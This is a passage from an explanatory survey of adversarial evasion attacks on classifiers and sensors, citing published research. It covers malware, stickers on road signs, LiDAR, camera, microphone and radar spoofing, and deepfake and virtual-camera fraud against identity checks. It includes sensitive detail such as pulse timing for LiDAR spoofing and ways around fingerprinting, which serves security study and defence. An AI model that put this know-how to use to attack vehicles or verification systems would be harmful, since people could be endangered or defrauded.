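- **Preserved semantics.** The program must still do what the attacker wants. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker relies on a set of tests.
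- **Plausibility.** The result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edits must survive any clean-up that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs. One earlier attack added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, and a defender could undo this by detecting the unused ones.

The list doesn't include a norm budget. Someone hiding malware can often add a lot of harmless material without affecting what the malware does, and Pierazzi and colleagues consider a cap on the number of changed features less relevant here.

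They also prove that an attack on a real program is possible only if a successful change exists in feature space, within the limits that real programs impose on features. A defender who could rule out every such change would therefore be safe. Their second result is that a successful change in feature space guarantees an attack on a real program only if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features with a valid edit. This is roughly true of digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but seldom of software. A successful attack on feature lists is therefore weak evidence that anyone could evade the detector with a working program.

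The constraints make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attacker with full knowledge could evade both DREBIN and a version hardened against such attacks. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce.

### Printed and worn objects

An attacker who alters a physical object doesn't control the pixels that reach the classifier. Suppose a camera has a 60° field of view and its images are 1,920 pixels wide. A road sign 75 cm across fills about 250 pixels at a distance of 5 metres but only 42 at 30 metres. If the attacker prints a pattern with one cell per pixel at 5 metres, each pixel at 30 metres averages about 36 cells. If each cell is independently +ε or −ε, the average typically has a size of about ε/6, so most of the perturbation disappears. Viewing the sign at an angle squeezes the pattern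 sideways and mixes its cells differently. Lighting and the printer's limited range of colours change it further.

The attacker can respond by optimising the pattern with EOT, which averages the gradients over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Fine detail that works from only one position contributes little to this average, so the optimisation tends to produce large, high-contrast shapes. These are usually easy to see, and the attacker has to hope that people will take them for decoration, graffiti or dirt.

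*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced EOT, tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle. The researchers had full access to an ImageNet classifier and optimised the turtle's surface colours over random viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting and printing errors. Of 100 photographs taken from various positions, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", the chosen target, gave 16 another wrong label and labelled 2 correctly.

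In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on spectacle frames to fool face recognition. They optimised each pattern over several photographs of the wearer, favouring smooth areas of printable colour. Three people wore the frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera and in steady light. The systems failed to recognise them in at least 80% of images in every test. Attempts to make the systems name a particular other person had success rates from about 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer, the target and the system.

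In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every photograph taken from a set of fixed distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Tom Brown and colleagues used a colourful sticker that they made no attempt to hide. They optimised it over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles so that a classifier would label a picture "toaster" whatever else was in it. In a physical demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The demonstration used a single scene, so it doesn't give a physical success rate.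 In digital tests with random placement, larger patches succeeded more often.

In most of these results, the attacker had full access to the classifier and the object was prominent in the image. A car's software has to find a small sign in a wide view, and outsiders can't read its weights.

### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy, using four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that recognised stop signs, 25 mph speed-limit signs or both. They tested three published attacks that hide a sign from an object detector: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt's team, adapted to detectors), SIB and FTE. The attacks' designers had not released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with the designers' advice. On the original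 surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE succeeded about as often as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often.

The researchers used two surrogate detectors to make stickers and tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. For each combination, they drove the car towards the altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other academic models.

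Both successful attacks were on the same car's recognition of stop signs, and they worked in all three runs. One used RP2, whose designers had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE failed on all four cars, although its designers had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every sale by five brands, although they tested only four models.

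#### Cars that remember signs

Wang's team found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. In what the researchers call spatial memorisation, a car that detects a sign even briefly stores it until the car has passed the sign's location.

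A hiding attack must therefore work during the car's whole approach, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability fⱼ in stretch j. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

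If each attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds in all five 3% of the time, and a false sign appears in at least one 97% of the time. Earlier papers had usually averaged success over all frames, which would give 50% for both.

The researchers then tested the three hiding attacks again, using printed stop signs and full access to each target detector, and estimated how often each would succeed against a car with such a memory.

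| Hiding attack | Average success over frames | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The formula treats the stretches as independent. If an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next, the true hiding rate could be higher.

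Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted every attack, and the only car that the attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably matter too. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used digital simulations to test how well SIB's false stop sign transfers between models. The sign succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector its designers had used to make it, but at most 20.4% of the time on seven others.

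#### Making a false sign appear

Attacks that create false signs have worked better on commercial cars, as the formula predicts. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that its attack consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to design posters that detectors would mistake for traffic signs but people would take for street art or advertising. They drove two commercial cars past 60 cm posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario, and moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false "5 km/h" or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

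The success rate per frame depended more on the conditions. Posters imitating a stop sign fooled a detector in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. On another detector tested, the rate fell from 100% within 10 metres to 17% between 25 and 30 metres. Only a few fooled frames are needed to deceive a car that remembers the signs it has detected.

Of 121 people who looked at the images, only 21% thought the false stop sign was real, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. Fewer than half (41%) thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find such a poster odd.

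The tests on commercial cars measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, warn that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm, because the error must also persist through the later stages of the vehicle's software. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the false signs from older attacks. Their detector recognised SIB's sign only from about 15 metres away, which left the car too little time to react.

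## Attacks on the sensor itself

An attack on the sensor sends a false physical signal into it, so the classifier receives data that don't match the scene, even though nobody has altered the scene, the stored data or the model. A sticker on a stop sign works differently, because the camera records the altered sign accurately. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, point out that sensor attacks are hard for the system to recognise, because the attacker never touches the sensor or interferes with how it processes and transmits measurements.

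### Stored data, jamming and projected light

An attacker who targets a car's sensor only has to get a signal to it, whereas one who changes pixel values in the car's memory after the sensor has recorded them needs access to the car's computer.

Jamming drowns out the real signal. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, by Xu, Han and colleagues, excludes jamming from its survey because it crudely blocks data and is usually easy to detect. For example, if a camera returns a completely white picture, the software can treat this as a fault and stop the car.

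Some attacks are harder to classify as spoofing or jamming. In high-frequency removal, the attacker floods a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) with so many false pulses that the measured points scatter at random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes this as both. Under either name, the attack has evaded the object detector if the detector keeps running and reports an empty road where there is a car.

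Projected images are another borderline case. A stop sign projected onto a wall works like a poster, because the camera records the wall accurately and a passing driver would see the same picture. If the attacker shines the light into the lens instead, the recorded image can contain a pattern that isn't on any surface in the scene, and this is a sensor-directed attack. Surveys don't always make this distinction. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles groups stickers, projectors and lasers together as attacks on cameras.

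Whether an infrared projection counts as an attack on the sensor depends on what the designers built the sensor to measure. People can't see infrared light, but some cameras respond to it. An infrared pattern on a road is physically present, but if the designers wanted the camera to record what a driver would see, the attack exploits an unintended response of the sensor. The same pattern would be an ordinary projection in front of a night-vision camera designed to record infrared light.

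### From the signal to the decision

Most sensors contain a transducer, which turns light, sound or motion into a weak electrical signal. Circuits then amplify the signal, filter out unwanted frequencies and convert the result into numbers. Software turns those numbers into the model's input. If s is the signal from the scene, a the attacker's signal, h the sensor and φ the software, the perturbation is

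δ = φ(h(s, a)) − φ(h(s, 0))

The attacker chooses a, not δ, and can produce only the perturbations that the sensor and software allow. Malware authors have a similar problem because they edit a program, not its list of features.

Cao and colleagues describe the rest of the path in Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu:

1. The LiDAR produces a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates and a brightness each.
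2. The software discards points outside the road and divides the area within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. It computes eight features for each cell, such as the number of points and the greatest height.
3. A neural network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle, and what kind of obstacle it is.
4. The software groups cells with a probability above 0.5 into objects, discards groups with low average confidence and draws a box around each of the rest.
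5. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next and estimates each object's speed.
6. Other modules predict where the objects will go and decide whether to brake, turn or continue.

A false signal can get into the point cloud and still have no effect on the car, because the network may not recognise it as an object or a later step may discard it.

### Signals that the sensor should not measure

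Some attacks use signals that the sensor was not designed to measure. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these signals out-of-band and divides them into two types. An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as laser light that a microphone registers as sound.

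Several physical effects make this possible:

- **Saturation.** Above some strength, the sensor returns its maximum value whatever the real signal is.
- **Nonlinearity.** An amplifier's output contains a small term in the square of its input. When the input contains two tones, the square produces a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Inaudible tones at 30,000 and 31,000 hertz therefore produce an audible one at 1,000 hertz.
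- **Aliasing.** A converter that samples a signal 1,000 times a second can't distinguish a tone at 1,010 hertz from one at 10 hertz, so a fast vibration can look like a slow movement.
- **Resonance.** Tiny moving parts in motion sensors vibrate strongly when sound reaches them at the right frequency.
- **Antenna effects.** Wires inside the sensor pick up radio waves, which add a false voltage to the real signal.

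Xiao and colleagues explain that manufacturers mostly test a sensor's accuracy with the signals it is supposed to measure, so its documentation rarely describes how it responds to other signals. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. However, not every possible route into a sensor allows a practical attack. For example, ordinary electromagnetic interference rarely affects the microscopic moving parts of motion sensors, probably because its wavelength is far too long.

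Not all attacks on sensors use out-of-band signals. Xiao and colleagues exclude laser attacks on LiDAR because a LiDAR is supposed to detect laser pulses. However, it can't always distinguish its own pulses from those of another source.

### Cameras

The simplest attack on a camera is to saturate it with bright light. Lasers can do this from more than 10 metres away, although keeping the beam on the lens at that distance often requires a fixed setup. Saturation usually ruins the image rather than producing a wrong label chosen by the attacker. More selective attacks with lasers or infrared light have caused camera systems to misread traffic lights or detect objects that weren't there. According to Zhang and colleagues, these attacks depend on the surrounding light and work less well on nearby objects, which fill more of the image and show more detail.

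Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image one row at a time, so a flickering light can brighten some rows but not others. If a camera starts reading a new row every 20 microseconds and exposes each row only very briefly, a 2-millisecond flash produces a bright band about 100 rows high. An attacker who can time the flashes has some control over where the bands fall. One defence is to read the rows in a random order.

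Sound can blur a camera's images by interfering with its stabiliser, which uses motion sensors to detect shaking and compensate for it. Sound at the sensors' resonant frequency makes them register movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser's correction then blurs the image, which can cause the classifier to miss or mislabel an object. The attacker controls the perturbation only indirectly, through the sound. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that combines sound with a printed patch. The detector works normally when only the patch is present but makes a mistake when sound also blurs the image.

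These attacks need a sound source that is close to the camera and carefully aimed. Background noise and the way the sensor is mounted can make them fail. Xiao and colleagues found a maximum range of 7.7 metres for sound attacks on motion sensors and other sensors not designed to detect sound.

Electromagnetic interference can add false voltages to a sensor's wiring before the converter turns the signal into numbers. In a camera, this could change pixel values without any change in the light. These attacks generally have a short range because the attacker has to aim precisely at the vulnerable part. Zhang and colleagues' list of attacks that researchers have so far neglected includes using interference to blur images until a tracker loses an object.

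### Microphones

An attacker can use ultrasound against a microphone by making the strength of an inaudible tone follow the waveform of a spoken command. The amplifier's nonlinearity recovers the command, and the speech recogniser receives it as if someone had said it aloud. The longest range in the survey by Xiao and colleagues is about 20 metres. More power would increase the range but can make the sound audible.

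A laser beam whose brightness follows a voice command heats the microphone's membrane and makes it move slightly, much as sound would. Researchers have done this from up to 25 metres away, with the laser on a tripod.

In both cases the speech recogniser may transcribe the recording perfectly. The system mistakenly treats the recording as speech, so the attack deceives the sensor without necessarily fooling a classifier. A system that also checks the speaker's identity is harder to attack, and Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that replayed commands sent by ultrasound don't easily pass such a check. To pass it, the attacker must also make the injected sound an adversarial example for the speaker classifier.

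### LiDAR

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light c, so

distance = ct/2

Light travels about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Because the light travels out and back, an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds later makes an object appear about 15 metres farther away. An attacker who sends a false pulse at the right time therefore creates a point at a chosen distance.

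Placing a false point beyond the attacker is easy. If the attacker stands 20 metres from the LiDAR and waits 100 nanoseconds before answering each pulse, the point appears at 35 metres. A point at 5 metres is harder to fake, because its echo must arrive 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires and the attacker's pulse needs 67 nanoseconds to reach the sensor. The attacker has to fire before the LiDAR, which is possible only if the LiDAR's timing is predictable.

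#### Fooling the detector as well

Cao and colleagues tried to make Apollo detect an obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car. They first injected patterns from earlier work, such as a false wall, at various angles. None of these produced an obstacle after the neural network had processed the points, probably because their equipment could inject points only within a horizontal angle of 8°. At 5 metres this covers about 70 centimetres, less than half the width of a car.

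They then looked for small groups of points that the network would mistake for an obstacle. They measured on a bench how many false points they could create and where, and built these limits into their model of the attack. They also included Apollo's later filtering steps in the loss, because the software can discard an object even if the network gives it a high score. With white-box access to the system, following the gradient succeeded 30% of the time on average. The search kept getting stuck at poor local solutions, so they first sampled many positions and then optimised from them, which raised the success rate to about 75%.

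Only the LiDAR measurements involved real laser pulses. Cao and colleagues tested the effect on driving in Apollo's simulator, using recorded road data. The false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and prevented a car stopped at a traffic light from setting off. The results show that optimisation can make up for a weak physical signal, but not that the whole attack would work on a road.

#### Tests on moving vehicles

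Newer LiDARs fire at slightly random times, which makes their pulses difficult to predict. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether an echo matches the pulses the LiDAR sent. Manufacturers introduced both features mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. The high-frequency removal attack doesn't need to predict the timing, because it sends so many false pulses that some will arrive at almost any moment. The real echoes get lost, and the objects they came from disappear from the data.

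Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested this at realistic speeds. Earlier experiments had used vehicle speeds of at most 5 km/h and ranges of at most 15 metres. The researchers built a roadside device that found and followed a LiDAR on an approaching vehicle from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the target object at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they take as its braking distance. The vehicle needs more than five seconds to cover those 90 metres.

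Sato's team also adapted the attack to LiDARs with fingerprinting. The fingerprint is probably the interval between two pulses, so a rapid stream of false pulses sometimes matches it by chance. A faster stream matches more often but overheats the laser. The adapted attack therefore uses the LiDAR's known scanning pattern to fire only while the LiDAR is scanning the attacked area. On three commercial LiDARs, it removed more than 96% of the points within that area. Against a vehicle at 60 km/h, it succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away.

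In a separate experiment, a vehicle controlled by the open-source program Autoware failed to detect a car-sized object and crashed into it. Sato and colleagues ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. They have therefore shown that the attack works at speed and that it can cause a crash, but they have not shown it causing a crash at speed. The roadside attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height.

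#### Interference instead of light

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked five commercial LiDARs with electromagnetic interference. They shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres, removed points, injected false ones and switched some LiDARs off. They injected more than 16,000 points on one popular model, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the best earlier laser attack.

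The interference could remove points without imitating or drowning out an echo. A LiDAR has sensors that monitor its condition, such as its temperature. False readings from these sensors can make the LiDAR wrongly detect a fault and treat its point cloud as invalid. Switching off a LiDAR this way is closer to sabotage than evasion, because the car's software can detect that the data have stopped.

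Jin and colleagues combined emulated attacks with physical tests on LiDARs, using five object detection models. They hid an object from 5 metres away without precise aiming, but their tests in motion were only feasibility trials. They needed to know which model of LiDAR was in use but not the detector's weights, which is much less knowledge than Cao and colleagues assumed.

| Study | How the researchers tested it | Main result |
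|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | LiDAR on a bench, driving decisions in a simulator | About 75% success in creating a false obstacle |
| Sato and colleagues, high-speed test | Real vehicle at 60 km/h | At least 96% success in hiding an object until 20 metres away |
| Sato and colleagues, full driving system | Real vehicle at 5 km/h, controlled by Autoware | Crash into an undetected object |
| Jin and colleagues | Emulation, physical tests and feasibility trials in motion | An object hidden from 5 metres away |

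### Radar

Car radars typically send radio waves whose frequency rises steadily, then compare the echo with the wave they are sending at that moment. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, an echo that took 0.1 microseconds is 1 megahertz lower than the outgoing wave, which means the object is 15 metres away. An attacker who imitates the wave with an extra delay can create a false object or make a real one seem farther away. Other attacks make the radar measure the wrong direction, and a strong enough signal can hide an object by saturating the receiver.

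The attacker must match the radar wave's timing and rate of change. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that require these values in advance and others that estimate them by observing the radar. Radar signals weaken with distance, which limits the attack's range. Moving a false object along a believable path also takes a continuous series of well-timed signals. Some attacks resemble stickers more than spoofing, because they send no signal and instead use specially structured tags that reflect the radar's own waves misleadingly.

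### Checking the signal

The most direct defence is to stop the false signal at the sensor. Designers can make microphones less sensitive to ultrasound, shield the wiring and improve the filters. These measures cost money and can weaken the wanted signal. They don't help against laser attacks on LiDAR, because the false signal is the same kind of signal the sensor needs to receive.

Fingerprinting addresses this problem, but Sato and colleagues defeated the simple version. A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by chance but needs more pulses. Doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Using more power for authentication would also shorten the LiDAR's range.

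*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that varies the strength of the pulses as well as their timing, so a false pulse has to match both. The prototype measured distances up to 120 metres. When its designers applied the method to measured sensor data, it protected 73% of the point cloud under attack, though attackers have had little time to adapt to the design.

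Fingerprinting doesn't help when the false reading comes from the LiDAR's own pulses. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes real-world tests in which moving mirrors redirected pulses from a LiDAR with fingerprinting. The attack caused errors of up to 6.03 metres in the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which isn't a classification task. Zhang and colleagues also cite reflective objects that hid obstacles from LiDAR detectors, at distances down to 5 metres.

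Cleaning up the point cloud afterwards is also difficult. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds* explains that high-frequency removal leaves nearly random noise and the false points look statistically the same as real ones. The paper therefore tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform of the returning light, which contains information the LiDAR discards when it reduces each echo to a point.

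### Combining several sensors

If an attacker removes a car from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Fusing data from several sensors is therefore a common defence, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Many published success rates probably overstate the danger to cars that use sensor fusion.

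However, fusion commonly gives more weight to readings that seem more certain, in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is a reading's typical error. Suppose a car estimates its position from GPS, with a typical error of 1 metre, and LiDAR, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. GPS then has a weight of about 1%, and a false GPS reading 2 metres off moves the estimate by only 2 centimetres. If poor conditions raise the LiDAR's error to 2 metres, GPS gets 80% of the weight and the same false reading moves the estimate by 1.6 metres. Xiao and colleagues cite an attack in which the attacker waits until GPS dominates and then takes over the position estimate. Other attackers have made a false LiDAR object outweigh the camera by choosing its position carefully.

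An attacker could also deceive two sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied a false object that appears at the same place in the camera image and the LiDAR data. They proposed projecting an infrared pattern onto the road and injecting matching points into the LiDAR data. The detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 street scenes (85.5%), more often for cars (88%) than for pedestrians (83%).

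Khan and Hasan simulated the attack without any physical signals. They pasted an image patch into each photograph and added a cluster of points to the LiDAR file. They took their false cars and pedestrians from real scenes, so it isn't surprising that the detector recognised them. The result supports the claim that fusion can't reject false camera and LiDAR data that agree, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could produce such data on a road. The two signals would have to line up within tens of milliseconds while the car moved, and sunlight could wash out the infrared pattern.

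Fusion also creates a weakness, because it depends on the sensors' data arriving together. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recorded driving scene, the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although neither sensor had received a false signal. They chose this delay themselves, but cite attacks that slow processing by more than 8 seconds in some cases.

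Adding more sensors of the same kind helps less if one signal can reach them all. For example, interference on a shared power cable can affect every sensor connected to it. Sensors that work on different principles are a better check. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked LiDAR localisation in real environments, then built a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate of the vehicle's movement with one from motion sensors. The defence detected the attack and reduced the position error. An attacker could try to disturb the motion sensors with sound too, but would have to get close and know the sensors' resonant frequencies.

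### Checking over time

Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so an attack that hides an object in a few scattered frames usually fails. A false object also has to last for several frames before the car reacts. Software can check whether a detected object moves plausibly and obeys the laws of optics. For example, a real van blocks laser pulses, so a LiDAR shouldn't detect the road directly behind it, but it still detects the road behind a van made of injected points.

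These checks work best against brief or imprecise attacks. The high-speed tests by Sato and colleagues show that an attacker can sometimes hide an object for long enough. Hiding an object also leaves no false object to inspect, although unexpected gaps or noise in the point cloud might reveal the attack.

A tracker can make a small error worse. In an experiment with recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history. The new track was too short for the software to predict the vehicle's movement, although the detector had detected it throughout. The researchers changed the label directly in the data, and other trackers may handle changed labels differently.

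Attackers have difficulty injecting a convincing object right in front of a car with current equipment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead create a false vehicle farther away and move it so that the software predicts a collision and brakes. This would require a steady sequence of false signals, and in earlier work on prediction attacks, sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one. Apollo also smooths each object's path and may ignore predictions for slow objects, which would block some versions of the attack.

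## Evasion outside the laboratory

Criminals evade classifiers, but the documented cases look little like the attacks in research papers. The most direct evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector.

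### A month of phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page to identify logos, compare the page with genuine ones and look for login forms. If the combined score is inconclusive, a human analyst decides. In July 2022, the score was inconclusive for 9,174 pages connected with the 40 domains that phishers imitated most.

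Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these screenshots until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. They discarded the others as merely unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The table shows what they found in the 100.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
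| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping and stretching make it hard for software to read the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

The sample shows that crude, visible changes are enough to lower a commercial detector's confidence. It doesn't show how common evasion is, because the reviewers chose to stop at 100 pages. It also can't rule out gradient attacks. The sample excluded pages that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, which is the result a good gradient attack would aim for. The reviewers also chose pages by eye, so they would probably have missed a perturbation too faint to see.

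Even when a trick is visible, researchers can't tell from it how the attacker thought of it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they would have to ask the attackers to be certain. They still think the attackers probably didn't use gradients, because an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to do anything harder. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

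### Fraud against face verification

Banks and government agencies that enrol people online often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. One classifier decides whether the faces match. Another, the liveness detector, decides whether a live person is in front of the camera. A good fake of the victim's face should match the document, so a fraudster mainly has to evade the liveness detector.

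Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or submitted pictures and videos of other people to claim unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. The figure includes only attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't show what share of all attempts succeeded.

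Eric Jaklitsch was sentenced to 6.75 years in prison for one of these frauds. According to the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California (*New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*), he used stolen identities to file at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, more than the $2.5 million that Vassilev and colleagues give for the scheme. His sentence also covered a separate loan fraud.

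According to the blog Frank on Fraud, Jaklitsch wore wigs both in his selfies and in the photographs on his fake driving licences. If so, the face matcher correctly matched the two pictures, which showed the same man, and the system's mistake was to accept a forged licence in another person's name. Vassilev and colleagues write that he used the wigs to evade face recognition. The wigs may have helped against a different check, a search for one face across many claims, though ID.me's own investigation eventually identified him.

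Newer cases involve software that changes the face. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes the Amsterdam trial of a man who, prosecutors said, had opened the accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with doctored images of his own face. He had obtained some of the identity documents by advertising a flat and asking applicants for a copy of theirs. The bank started investigating when an application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. The defendant said that somebody else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely. Van Dijke's *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (2026) reported in June that he had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

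In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man accused of impersonating more than 30 people to obtain digital signatures. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) explains that he appeared in video calls with a forged identity card, used software to replace his face with the one on the card, and shone coloured bulbs on the card to imitate its holograms. The face swap failed briefly during one call and exposed him. Police counted 38 attempts but have not said how many succeeded. If a human agent judged the calls, the fraud deceived a person and not necessarily a classifier.

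A case in the Indian state of Gujarat more clearly involved automated liveness checks. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports the arrest of four people accused of using general-purpose AI services to make videos of their victims blinking. They allegedly played the videos on a screen in front of the camera, which let them change the phone numbers linked to the victims' national identity records. The gang then received the one-time passwords for the victims' accounts, opened bank accounts and applied for loans.

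#### Replacing the camera

A fraudster can also bypass the phone's camera with a virtual camera, a program that supplies a prepared or altered video to an app as if it came from the lens. The fraudster can replace the video inside the phone because they own the phone. This isn't strictly a sensor-directed attack, because no false signal enters the sensor.

Criminals can buy the necessary software. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* summarises MIT Technology Review's investigation of 22 public Telegram channels and groups. Sellers offered stolen biometric data, virtual cameras, and code that alters a bank's app to open the virtual camera. They claimed their tools could defeat the checks used by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the banks BBVA and Revolut. All three companies said they knew of such bypasses. Nobody knows how often the tools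 work, partly because a bank may not notice a successful bypass.

Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* proposes injection attack detection, which looks for signs that a video did not come from a real camera. This doesn't require a face classifier that is robust to small perturbations. In the Californian, Dutch and Spanish cases, investigators also caught the suspects through other evidence, such as a mismatched photograph or a software glitch. But more careful frauds may have gone undetected.

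### Tests by researchers on commercial products

Researchers have evaded commercial security products with methods closer to those in the academic literature. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, collects many examples in a catalogue called ATLAS. Vassilev and colleagues describe several of them:

- Researchers found a universal evasion attack on a malware detector from the company Cylance.
- Palo Alto Networks reported attacks on two deep learning detectors. One looks for the traffic that malware exchanges with its operators, and the other for the web addresses that networks of infected computers generate automatically.
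- Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection, as described earlier.

Vassilev and colleagues say that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals. The demonstrations show that products on sale were vulnerable, but not that anybody had exploited the weakness. The same applies to the tests described earlier on Gmail's file classifier and on commercial traffic-sign recognition.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases labelled "real-world", mostly from ATLAS, and questions whether many of them pose a serious risk. In some, a realistic attacker would have gained nothing useful. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. The paper also suggests design changes to each system that could have reduced the risk.

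That criticism does not apply well to the Cylance case. Malware authors want to evade detectors, and a universal attack is easy to reuse because the same change works on many files.

### Whether research studies the right attacker

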